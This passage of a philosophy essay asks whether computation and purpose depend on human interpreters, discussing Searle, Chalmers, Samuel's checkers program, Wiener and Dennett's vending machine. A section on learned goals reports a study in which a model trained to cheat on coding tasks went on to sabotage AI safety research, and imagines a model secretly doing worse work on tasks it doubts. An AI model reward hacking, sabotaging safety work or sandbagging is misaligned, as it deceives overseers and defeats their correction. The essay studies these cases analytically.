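4. Let *a* stand for A and *b* for B. The rock has then gone through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton should.

Much of the computation here seems to happen in choosing the labels, because nobody can sort the rock's states into *a* and *b* without first working out which state the automaton should be in at each minute. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* argues that thought experiments of this kind fail because of computational complexity.

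Chalmers's own objection is that a system implements an automaton only if it would follow all of the automaton's rules, including those for transitions that never occur. To implement the rule that B follows A, the system must go into *b* whenever it is in *a*, however it got there. The rock fails this test because slightly different weather at 12:03 might have put it into some other state. If the automaton also has a rule that D follows C, the system must have a state for C that would lead to its state for D, even if it never enters either. The rock copies only one run of the automaton, whereas a computer running WordStar would have shown a different letter if the user had pressed a different key.

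At least for logical functions, facts about what would have happened have to count, contrary to the title of Bishop's rejoinder to Chalmers, *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002). A broken gate whose output is stuck at low gives the right answer for AND for three of the four input combinations. Even if its inputs are never both high, it is not an AND gate, because its output would still be low if they were.

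But Chalmers found that this requirement is not enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which is a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in. If the dial has enough positions, the combinations of clock state and dial position can stand for every state of any automaton without inputs, and all the required transitions are reliable. Many ordinary objects contain both, since marks on a rock can serve as a dial. So Chalmers added a requirement about structure, which Shagrir summarises in *Computation, implementation, cognition*. The automata that matter for the mind have states made up of many parts, and each transition depends on how those parts combine. Very few physical systems have the internal structure needed to implement a complicated automaton of this sort. WordStar stores the text, the cursor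 position and the margins separately, and a keystroke changes some but not others. Searle has given no reason to think that a wall has parts that depend on one another and on a keyboard in this way.

Chalmers's full reply is a good answer to the wall and the rock, but it does not help with the gate. Every transition in the gate's table is reliable, including those for inputs that nobody ever applies, whether high stands for 1 or for 0. Shagrir makes the same point about his three-range gate. Its readings group neighbouring voltages, as engineers normally do when they design digital circuits, whereas Putnam's definition of *a* groups unrelated states. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several automata and is not troubled by it. His example is a powerful computer that runs two programs at once, but that computer does separate work for each program, while in Shagrir's circuit the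 same voltages in the same wires at the same time implement both automata.

Searle expected something like Chalmers's reply, and thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He saw a deeper problem, which is that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". Being a 1 or a 0 is not a physical property like mass, so a voltage is a 1 only for someone who treats it as a 1. The gate supports this better than the wall does. Searle distinguishes this point from his Chinese room argument, which takes the symbols as given and concerns whether they have meaning. Blackmon (2013) replies in *Searle's Wall* that similar reasoning about motion and about meaning would lead to conclusions that nobody accepts. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the platform, but it does not follow that motion exists only in the minds of observers. Similarly,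 it may be an objective fact that the gate computes AND relative to one labelling and OR relative to another. This leaves open what, if anything, makes one labelling the right one.

### Content and use

According to *Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst, 2016), Mark Sprevak answers that the gate has a definite logical function only if its voltages have at least a minimal content. Something must make 5 volts represent 1 rather than 0.

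Shagrir defends a similar view with an argument about classification. One device can implement several automata at once, and the task determines which of them matters. Suppose two people add numbers with different machines, and only one of the machines would also work as a pair of OR gates. The machines are of the same kind while both are used for adding, but they stop being so if the owner of the more versatile one starts using it as a pair of OR gates. Nothing about the voltages has changed, so something else must determine which automaton matters. Shagrir argues that it is at least partly the content of the machine's states.

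On Shagrir's account, the specific content often does not matter. If low and medium voltages both stand for apples and high voltages stand for oranges, the three-range gate computes AND. It also computes AND if the contents are green and red instead. But if medium voltages stand for the same thing as high ones, the gate computes OR. He does not think that the circuit responds to these meanings. The voltages would behave the same way whatever they stood for, and the content only affects how to classify what they do.

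Sameness and difference of content do not determine whether the simpler gate, the one with the door sensors, is AND or OR. Even if we know that a high voltage means "closed" and a low one means "open", we also need to know which of the two counts as "true". It is not clear that this matters, since the two descriptions agree about the doors in every case. With three voltage ranges, the choice does affect what the gate's output indicates about the world. If two tanks have temperature sensors, low, medium and high voltages could mean cold, warm and hot. An alarm that goes off only when the gate's output is high will sound if both tanks are hot. A fan that starts when the output is medium or high will run if at least one tank is warm or hot. The gate serves as AND for the alarm and as OR for the fan, and an engineer can connect both at once.

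Whether an output is an error also depends on how the gate is used. Suppose a fault makes the output medium when both tanks are cold. The fan runs when it shouldn't, but the alarm correctly stays silent, so the output is a mistake for running the fan but not for sounding the alarm. Both purposes belong to the people who run the plant, and the gate itself is no worse off either way.

The alarm and the fan also suggest that a gate's use can settle whether it is AND or OR without appeal to content, because the difference between them is just the voltage that sets each one off. Egan argues similarly in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. In her view, the outside facts that determine how such a device reacts are causal facts, such as how a difference in voltage affects its behaviour, and not facts about what represents what. Any content that people ascribe to it is a "gloss" that does not explain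 what it does. Shagrir had pressed her on these cases in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, doubting that she could give content so small a role and still be a realist about computation. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* appeals instead to what the device is for.

Egan is right that thresholds are causal facts, and they explain why medium belongs with high for the fan and with low for the alarm. But somebody chose the fan and decided when it should start. If we ask whose purpose a manufactured gate serves, its causal description traces back to people's choices, much as its content does.

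Shagrir's view also matters for the many philosophers who hope to explain the content of thoughts by the computations that the brain performs. Gualtiero Piccinini objects that this explanation would be circular if content determined which computations those were. Shagrir replies that such a theory must then explain content itself in non-mental terms, and that describing computations doesn't provide this explanation. He accepts that the contents of a laptop's states may derive from its designers and users, while some other theory, perhaps one that appeals to information or biological function, may be true of the brain. If so, people supply part of what makes a laptop an adding machine, as well as the meaning of the numbers on its screen. That is more than the replay view needs for meanings, but it doesn't show that the same is true of every physical system.

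### Mechanism without content

With his mechanistic account, Piccinini aims to explain computation without appealing to content. As Dewhurst presents the account, a computing mechanism is a physical system that systematically transforms strings of digits. The digits here are physical units rather than numbers. Each is something, such as a voltage level, that the machine's components respond to in a particular way.

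Dewhurst compares the original gate with its mirror image, whose output is low only if both inputs are low. Either gate can serve as an AND gate with suitable labels. But if both are in the same circuit and each receives one high and one low input, the original gate's output is low and the mirror image's is high. Dewhurst thinks this physical difference is enough to say what each gate computes. By the same reasoning, Shagrir's gate works with three digits. Calling it AND or OR hides something about the mechanism, because each description treats two of the three digits as one.

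The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Dewhurst accepts that the gate's logical function is indeterminate until its voltages have content, but he denies that a device must compute a particular logical function in order to compute. According to Dewhurst, Piccinini concedes that Shagrir's device implements more than one computation and says that the context determines which of them explains most.

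Suppose one adding machine uses gates with two voltage ranges and another uses gates with three. Most people would say that they perform the same computation, but Dewhurst's position implies that they don't, even though they carry out the same algorithm, because one has two kinds of digit and the other has three. Pushed further, his reasoning might imply that no two machines ever perform the same computation, since no two are physically identical. He calls this a serious issue and is unsure how best to respond. One suggestion is to rely on experts, who can say that voltage matters to a circuit's computation and temperature does not. Biologists make similar choices when they decide which differences between two people's veins and arteries matter, and he thinks computer science is no worse off than biology.

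Searle held that a carburettor is anything that has a certain physical effect, whereas something is a computer because of the 1s and 0s that people assign to it. Dewhurst in effect treats a gate more like a carburettor, since on his account what it computes depends only on its effects. This seems a coherent use of the word "computation", but it makes the gate's computation independent of people by leaving out AND and OR, which are what most users want a gate for.

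### Does computation need a mapmaker?

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Lerchner argues that computation cannot produce consciousness, because no computation takes place without a conscious interpreter. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but says his findings do not reflect his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). His argument starts from a claim about symbols, which matters for meaning whether or not his conclusion follows.

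On the standard account, a physical system implements a computation if there is a mapping *f* from its physical states to abstract states under which their transitions match. When the system goes from physical state *p* to *p′*, the computation must go from abstract state *f(p)* to *f(p′)*. The voltages are in the machine, but Lerchner argues that the abstract states are concepts in the mind of an agent with experiences, whom he calls the mapmaker. The mapping that connects the voltages to those concepts is also in the mapmaker's mind. The abstraction fallacy is the mistake of treating the computation as if it belonged to the machine.

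He distinguishes two steps that people often confuse. Discretization is physical, as when a transistor settles at 5 volts and stays there. Alphabetization assigns such stable states to a fixed set of symbols, and only a mapmaker can do it. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the circuit, but it doesn't affect the computation, because the mapmaker treats both voltages as the same symbol.

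The distinction is useful, but the example proves less than Lerchner wants. If 2.0 and 2.1 volts are both well below the point at which the next gate switches, that gate responds to both in the same way, and would do so even if nobody had ever thought about it. This is Piccinini's idea of a digit. Lerchner replies that the mechanistic account still needs a mapmaker but hides the need: "The mechanism provides the ink. The mapmaker must provide the alphabet." That is fair about which voltage level counts as 1 and which as 0, since the circuit leaves this open. It is much less convincing about where one level ends and the next begins, because that depends partly on how the components respond.

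Lerchner's example is a device that goes through a series of voltages. Depending on the mapping, the series can be read as a melody, the same melody backwards, share prices or noise. But he considers only one sequence of states, so Chalmers's objection to the rock applies to some of these readings. A device that really keeps track of share prices would have gone through different voltages if the prices had been different. The AND/OR gate would support Lerchner's argument better, because it behaves correctly on both readings whatever the inputs are.

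The most doubtful step in Lerchner's argument is from the need for a mapping to the need for a conscious mapmaker. As mathematical functions, the AND and OR mappings both exist whether or not anyone has them in mind, but the gate lacks anything to make one of them the relevant one. A conscious person can do that, but Lerchner needs to show that nothing else can. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, agree with him that there is no computation without representation, and that a switch read as 0 for up and 1 for down could just as validly be read the other way round. They also require a "representational entity" that uses the representation, but in their theory it need not be human or conscious, and could be a bacterium. In a heating system, they treat the thing that the thermostat controls as the thermostat's user, or at least as a stand-in for the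 ultimate user. The stand-in shows how easily people's purposes can seem to belong to their equipment. The bacterium is a stronger counterexample, since nobody installed its signalling system.

*The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts Lerchner's argument in full but says that he leaves three conditions on the mapmaker underspecified. *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* praises some of his concepts but sets out to find flaws in his argument, and rejects as absurd the claim that no one could ever build a conscious system. According to Bishop and Nasuto's *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), another critic, Seraphina, accuses Lerchner of circularity. The charge has some merit. Lerchner says that a program that sorts data into clusters has not formed a concept of red, because it has no experience of red. If having a concept requires experience by definition,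 it follows trivially that only something with experience can map voltages to concepts. Bishop and Nasuto answer that the circularity lies in the opposing argument that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Even if they are right, Lerchner's argument could still be circular.

Their paper is largely sympathetic to Lerchner but shows that little of his argument is new. They trace it to Alfred Korzybski's remark that the map is not the territory, to Searle, and to a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues, who defined computation as the behaviour of a physical system under an interpretation. They illustrate that definition with the AND/OR gate. Another precursor is *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), in which Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores describe programs that treat the contents of a computer's memory as positions on a screen and unexpectedly produce regular patterns,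 some of them circular. The idea of a circle played no part in the design of such a program, though one might say that it draws one. Bishop has imagined someone using a chess program to control a strip of coloured lights, with each lamp standing for a square of the board. This indeterminacy differs from the gate's, because the program goes through the same steps whether they concern a game or a light display.

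Bishop and Nasuto also argue against mechanistic accounts. Defenders of these accounts, such as David Kaplan and Carl Craver, say that a good computational model must correspond to the parts and causes of the actual mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto reply that such a model is a better map, but still a map, because somebody has to decide where the system ends and which of its states to count as the same.

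Marcin Miłkowski, another mechanist, has suggested that natural selection can take the place of the engineer. An evolved mechanism would then compute whatever helped the organism to survive, with no need for an interpreter. Bishop and Nasuto accept that selection can give a mechanism a function, but deny that it can determine which computation the mechanism performs, because a mechanism with a given function still fits several computational descriptions, as the gate does.

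They are right about the labels, but this matters less for meaning than they suggest. Suppose a nerve cell makes an animal flee only when it both sees and hears a predator. A biologist can describe the cell as computing AND, with 1 for a signal, or OR, with 1 for the absence of one. Selection cannot favour either description, since both say that the animal flees in the same circumstances. But it can favour fleeing in those circumstances over fleeing at every noise. If that history gives the cell's activity a content, it will be something like "predator here" under either description.

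## A checkers program that beat its author

Whoever connected the alarm and the fan to the gate knew what each was for and which voltage would start it. A machine that learns can end up with preferences nobody chose, so it is a harder test for the replay view about purposes.

The view is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. *Ada Lovelace* (2012), which reprints the note, shows that she meant this as a warning against exaggerating the engine's powers. In a passage that Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* reproduces, she adds that she expected the engine to advance knowledge indirectly, because putting mathematics into a form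 suited to it would throw new light on many subjects.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treats Lovelace's remark as an objection to the idea that machines can think. He answers that she had no evidence of an engine that originated anything, but this doesn't show that no machine could. In response to the claim that machines never do anything really new, he asks who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from what they were taught. He also rejects the claim that machines never surprise anyone, since they often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thinks people overlook such surprises because they assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

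Turing is right that machines can surprise us, but surprise has little to do with purpose. The result of a long division can surprise the person doing it, yet nobody thinks the calculation was trying to achieve anything. His proposal to build a machine that learns as a child does is more relevant. He expected its teacher to know little about what was going on inside it. By the end of the decade, a checkers (draughts) program worked a little like this.

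### How the program learned

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, chose checkers because the rules are simple but no procedure known at the time could guarantee a win or a draw. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how his program looks ahead. It lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on, usually for at least three moves and for up to 20 when captures are possible. It can seldom search to the end of the game, so it scores each position where it stops. It then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. If one move leads to a position worth +20 or −5, depending on the reply, and another leads to +7 or +3, the program picks the second because its worst result is +3 rather than −5.

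The score is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × f₁) + (w₂ × f₂) + … + (w₁₆ × f₁₆)

Each *f* measures how the two sides compare on one feature of the board, such as control of the centre. Each *w* is a weight that sets how much that feature counts and whether it counts for or against the program. The program calculates the balance of pieces separately and adds it in.

To adjust the weights, the program compares the score it gave the board on its previous turn with the score it now gets by looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta is positive, the earlier position was better than it seemed, so the features that raised its score should probably have had more weight and those that lowered it less. The program makes these corrections indirectly, by keeping a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of delta. It gives the largest weight to the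 feature with the highest correlation and scales the other weights to match. If a feature's correlation turns negative, the program reverses the sign of its weight. If the correlation stays low, the program moves the feature to the back of a reserve list and replaces it with another.

For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After Alpha failed a few times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case it was stuck with a poor combination.

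| Part of the program | What Samuel fixed | What the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of checkers | All of them | Nothing |
| Balance of pieces | That it is good to have more than the opponent, and that a king is worth one and a half ordinary pieces | Nothing |
| Other features | A list of 38, and how to measure each one | Which 16 to use at any time |
| Weights of those features | The range of possible values, and the procedure for adjusting them | The size and sign of each weight |

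Samuel reports that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it. It played in its own style, never learning to open a game in the conventional way but soon playing a good middle game. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a corner of the board. Samuel reports in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters.

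The program could neither drop nor alter the term for the balance of pieces. If that term's sign were reversed, Samuel notes, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and would learn only to get better at that game. Fixing the term also prevented a useless solution. The learning procedure favours a score that stays the same as the game unfolds, and the program could otherwise have achieved this by relying on features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board.

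### The exchange in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, saw a general danger in programs like Samuel's. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejects the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He argues that machines can and do transcend some of their designers' limitations. He grants that a checkers machine may consider a fixed list of factors, but he finds originality in its tactics and even in how it weights those factors.

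Wiener was mainly concerned with control. He thought people might eventually understand any machine, but perhaps only after it had done its damage. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener therefore thought people should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

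Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine has no will and that only what someone put into it comes out, unless it malfunctions. He says the intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "or they are subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

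He held this view for decades. Samuel (1981), commenting on a paper Wiener wrote in the early 1950s, endorses its claim that the dangers of machines come from human stupidity and not from any "independent will and purpose" in the machines. He describes Wiener's later worries as an almost paranoid obsession.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than this suggests. In his warning, Wiener assumes that people put the purpose into the machine, and his bottle factory does exactly what its program requires. He adds that the purpose people put in may not be the one they had in mind. Samuel overlooks this when he speaks of the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance", because a programmer can specify something other than what they intend.

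### Whose preference is a learned weight?

After 42 games in a second series of tests, the largest weight was on a feature that combined freedom of movement with control of the centre. The next largest, a quarter of the size, was on placing kings in the centre. Samuel had not chosen either weight. On his view, the program's preference for some positions over others must therefore be a subsidiary intention derived from his own.

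In one sense it clearly is. Samuel describes the less important features as intermediate goals on the way to more important ones. A player may take the centre to win pieces, and win pieces to leave the opponent without a move, which ends the game. Each lesser aim derives from the greater one as a means to it. But people's intentions derive from one another in the same way. If an employee catches an early train because her boss wants her at a meeting, her intention derives from her boss's but is still her own.

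Samuel needs the stronger claim that his intentions and rules already settled what the program would prefer. But the rules only turn a series of games into a set of weights, and those weights depended heavily on the games. In the first series of 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them later returned to the top with the opposite sign. Samuel's best reply is that he intended the program to use whatever weights would win. A diner who tells a friend to order whatever is good gets what he asked for if the friend orders trout, but he didn't intend to eat trout in particular. Samuel likewise got the kind of weights he wanted without intending the particular ones the program reached.

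The standard for judging the weights came from Samuel. A weight is bad if it makes the program lose, and losing pieces counts as bad only because he fixed the sign of the term for pieces. The program developed its own preferences about kings and the centre, but they served a goal that Samuel had given it.

Strictly speaking, even that goal came from what Samuel wrote, not from what he intended. If he had accidentally reversed the sign, the program would have learned give-away checkers even though he wanted it to learn the ordinary game. A smaller accident of this kind did happen during part of the second series, when a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights. Samuel makes an exception for malfunctions, but this error hardly seems to be one, since the machine carried out its instructions.

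Turing's point about teaching is a further difficulty for Samuel. If a machine's purpose is not really its own because it came from rules and experience that somebody else supplied, many of a pupil's purposes are not really the pupil's either. A pupil, however, may come to think that checkers is a waste of time, whereas Samuel's program could never revise its preference for having more pieces. This difference may not settle the question, since people do not choose to dislike pain, and Dennett's example of a robot built to protect its owner raises a similar doubt about whether human purposes are people's own.

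### Purpose as feedback

Wiener had helped to give "purpose" a more exact sense 17 years before his exchange with Samuel. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. They are most interested in behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which signals from the goal indicate how far off course the object is and the object corrects its course. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict the positions of enemy aircraft.

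The account distinguishes a machine that has a purpose from one that only serves a purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A torpedo that seeks its target, however, is "intrinsically purposeful". Rosenblueth and colleagues apply the same analysis to people. Someone who reaches for a glass of water chooses the purpose, not the individual muscle movements. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, swing the glass further and further off course until the water spills. A machine swings off course in much the same way when its corrections are too strong.

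The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked almost every part of this. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that on their definition, a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it move. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly introducing human purposes. On his own view, a purpose requires a desire and a belief, though neither has to be conscious. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They asked him to imagine a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked whether it would make any important difference to the analysis if a mechanism rather than a person was steering.

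There seems to be at least one difference between a driver with a goal and a mechanism that steers by feedback. If the driver is after Jones and mistakes Smith for him, he is chasing the wrong man by his own standard. A mechanism that steers towards the nearest pedestrian has made no such mistake, though whoever sent it after Jones may be disappointed. Similarly, a torpedo that homes in on propeller noise and hits a decoy has failed only by the navy's standard, because its feedback worked perfectly. A person can also spend years looking for a treasure that does not exist and so cannot send any signals to guide the search.

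Feedback is still relevant to purpose, though these cases count against it as a complete account. Wimsatt (1970) writes in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that the critics mostly objected to the exclusive reliance on outward behaviour and to the word "teleological", while both sides took the concept of feedback more or less for granted. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes two related marks of goal-directedness that the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed. A system has plasticity if it can reach its goal by different routes, and persistence if it makes up for disturbances along the way. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that feedback only made such processes more precise, and that the inner program that started them was the essential part.

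Samuel's program shows plasticity and persistence, since it works out a new route to a win after every move its opponent makes. An early version that memorised positions did not always persist, however. In an ending with two kings against one, it could waste time indefinitely, because every available move still led to a win eventually and its scoring did not favour the quicker ones. Samuel gave it what he called a sense of direction by taking a little off the score for every extra move a win required. After that it took the most direct route to a win when it was ahead and delayed losing when it was behind.

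There is a good case that feedback and scoring explain how a machine pursues an end, but they do not make that end the machine's own. The cruise control in *The Things We Do* holds a car's speed uphill and downhill, but the driver chooses the speed.

### Can a logic machine want anything?

Taylor thought a purpose required a desire. McShea later argued, in *Machine wanting* (2013), that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, while logic deals in ideas and propositions, so no chain of pure logic can end in a want. McShea concludes that a machine that does nothing but logic will never want anything, and so will not be goal-directed in the way that deliberate human behaviour is.

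McShea is right that wanting doesn't follow from premises. Someone can accept that a move will win a piece, and that winning pieces tends to win games, without caring about either. But a running computer is a physical machine, not a chain of propositions. The sign that Samuel fixed was a physical state of an IBM 704, and if he had reversed it, the machine would have made different moves. Whether such a state is a want is still open to dispute, and the fact that logic alone never produces wants doesn't settle it.

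McShea's theory is more compatible with machines wanting things than his conclusion about logic suggests. He thinks that in every goal-directed system a small thing moves inside a larger field, which directs it but leaves it free enough to stray and come back. He allows that the field could be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate wanting, though he suspects that a physical field would work better and might need new hardware. Samuel described his program's learning as a search for the highest point in a space of possible scoring systems, where a lower peak could trap it. The weights wandered through this space, and the results of play pushed them back towards better values. This looks loosely like McShea's structure, but nothing else about the program suggests that it cared whether it won.

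### Goals that nobody rewarded

Samuel set his program's goal, and the program found its own way to reach it. Some later systems have learned to pursue something other than what their makers rewarded. The freshwater plankton that Okasha discusses are a rough parallel. They rise and sink each day in response to light, but natural selection probably favoured the habit because it helps them avoid predators. An experimenter could use artificial lamps to make them rise or sink when this gives them no such protection.

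Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated two possible goals of a neural network in much the same way. They trained it on a platform game by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

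The best defence of the replay view is that people built levels in which the coin was always at the end, so the network learned only what they had put in. That defends Lovelace's remark better than Samuel's. None of the researchers intended the network to run past coins, and doing so was not a means to anything they had rewarded. A defender could say instead that the network had no goal, only a habit of moving right. This is possible, since the behaviour alone does not show whether the network was trying to reach the wall or simply moving right. But the defender would then have to deny that the network has a purpose, rather than say that the purpose belongs to its makers.

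The way people describe a task to a language model can affect what training produces. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned the reward. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage AI safety research. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other misconduct mostly disappeared. A defender of the replay view can fairly say that human words made the difference, but the researchers had to run the experiment to find out what effect those words would have, and they had not rewarded the sabotage.

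Suppose, as a harder case, that a model had ethical doubts about some of its tasks and secretly did worse work on them, though nobody had rewarded it for this. On the replay view, the model might have picked up these doubts from things people had written or rewarded. But people who write about ethics are not telling anyone to do poor work in secret, so it would be hard to say whose intention the model was carrying out.

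### An algorithm and a constitution

A case from mathematics would test Lovelace's remark more directly. Suppose researchers ask a language model for a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The model supplies the main ideas of a new method, and the researchers only check and simplify it.

Nobody could have told the model to carry out this method step by step, because nobody knew the method. Defenders of the replay view would do best to give up the claim that machines originate nothing and keep the claim about purposes. The problem mattered to the researchers before the model worked on it, and they would decide whether the answer was worth publishing. The model would then be like the hired guide, who knows the way but walks where the client wants to go. Samuel treated the two claims as one when he argued that nothing comes out of a machine unless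 someone put it in.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is a more favourable case for Samuel, because Anthropic wrote down its intentions and uses the text in training. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that the document mostly gives reasons for acting in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles, but that it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. If a model trained on it turns out to be honest, Samuel could say that the honesty is Anthropic's purpose, specified in advance.

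But the sign that Samuel fixed took effect as soon as he entered it, whereas a training text works only if the model learns from it what its writers meant. Anthropic allows for failure here by asking its models to generally put not undermining human oversight first when aims conflict, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This precaution would be unnecessary if models were certain to acquire the values their makers wrote down. Samuel might have called the flawed values malfunctions, and by Anthropic's standard they would be, but the model would still act on them.

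## A vending machine sent to another country, and a robot built to protect its owner

A machine can malfunction only if it has a purpose, and its purpose can change while the machine stays the same. Dennett's example is the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine. When a customer inserts a quarter, the tester normally goes into a physical state Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. In a loose sense, Q means "US quarter here now". Sometimes the tester goes into Q when someone inserts a slug, a worthless disc of the right size and weight, and sometimes it doesn't go into Q when someone inserts a good quarter.

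These are mistakes because the tester's designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters, not because of anything in its mechanism. The same laws of physics explain why quarters trigger Q and why some slugs do. Someone who knew only how the tester worked could equally well call it a detector of quarters or slugs, in which case neither response would be a mistake.

Now somebody ships the machine to Panama, whose currency includes the quarter-balboa. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. The designs differ, but the coins match in weight, thickness, diameter and metal, so a standard vending machine cannot tell them apart. A quarter-balboa puts the tester into the same physical state as a US quarter did, but in the machine's new job that state means "quarter-balboa here now". A US quarter now counts as a slug, as a quarter-balboa did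 in the United States.

When the tester accepts its first quarter-balboa in Panama, it could be detecting the coin correctly or mistaking it for a US quarter. Dennett, following Millikan, thinks this depends on how the machine got there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose it because it would accept quarter-balboas, then detecting them is already its function, and it gets the first one right. If it arrived through a shipping mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones count as detecting quarter-balboas once somebody notices how useful the machine is and puts it to work. A counter that carries on from the machine's total in the United States makes no difference.

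The content therefore depends on the machine's users rather than its maker, as with the reprinted map. They are also the ones who lose money when the machine accepts a slug.

In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) explains that he chose a device too simple for anyone to argue about. When he first raised the case, the philosopher Jerry Fodor dismissed it as irrelevant on the grounds that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett challenges people who believe there are deeper facts about what a person's thoughts mean. He asks which feature of a person lets them appeal to anything besides purposes and surroundings.

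Dennett's human parallel is Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose somebody moves Jones to a planet that has schmorses instead of horses, and only a trained biologist could tell the two apart. When Jones sees a schmorse, does he wrongly believe it is a horse, or rightly believe it is a schmorse? Dennett doubts that this question has an answer, though many people feel that it must have one, even if nobody can find it.

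Unlike the tester, Jones could say, if a biologist told him about schmorses, that he had meant horses all along. But another of Dennett's cases makes this difference less decisive. A tribe uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call it glug too. After a chemistry lesson they will have to choose whether the word covers both gases, but Dennett sees no reason to think the choice reveals what they meant before. Jones might be making a similar choice without realising it.

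### Proper function

The franchise-holder gave the tester a new proper function by selecting it for a new job. No one selects hearts or eyes, but natural selection can play the same role. According to an influential definition by the philosopher Karen Neander, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proper function of a part of an organism is whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part.

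This definition excludes side effects. Hearts make a rhythmic sound, but selection favoured them because they pump blood. The definition also allows for failure, since a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood.

Functions can change in nature, as the vending machine's did in Panama. Penguins descend from birds that flew, but their flippers are not for flying, so some versions of the theory count only recent selection. The shipping mistake also has a natural counterpart. The philosopher Elliott Sober asks whether, if the first stegosaurus with fins on its back got them through a chance mutation, those fins were an adaptation for cooling. He is inclined to say that they were not, but that its descendants' fins were. More strangely, the theory implies that an exact duplicate of a person that came together by chance would at first have no functions and therefore no thoughts.

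Robert Cummins defines a part's function as what it contributes to the working of the whole system, regardless of the part's history. This makes it harder to explain how a part can have a function it cannot perform, which is the feature of functions that theories of content need most.

### A doorbell and a compass

Teleosemantics explains content through such functions. Dretske's version starts from what he calls natural meaning. A doorbell's ring naturally means that someone is pressing the button only when someone is. If a short circuit sets the bell off, the ring does not naturally mean that anyone is there, so natural meaning can never be false. Feser (2010) explains that we count such a ring as a false alarm only because of what we use doorbells for. Dretske calls what the ring is supposed to indicate its functional meaning. But people gave doorbells and thermometers their functions,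 so Dretske also needs functions that do not depend on anyone's purposes.

Dretske insists on this because he thinks a theory of thought should be like a recipe. A recipe for candy can't include candy as an ingredient. In a passage that Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* reproduces, he says a recipe for thought likewise can't include anyone's interpretations, because interpretations are themselves thoughts. He is arguing against interpretationism and similar theories.

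Dretske does allow aboutness among the ingredients, because he thinks things much simpler than minds have it. *Dretske's Compass*, from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, sets out his argument that even a compass has original intentionality. If a ship is anchored exactly at the magnetic north pole, a compass needle points towards the ship, but it indicates north, not the ship. How we describe the thing matters, as it does with hopes about Jones and the Mad Strangler, whether or not anybody reads the compass.

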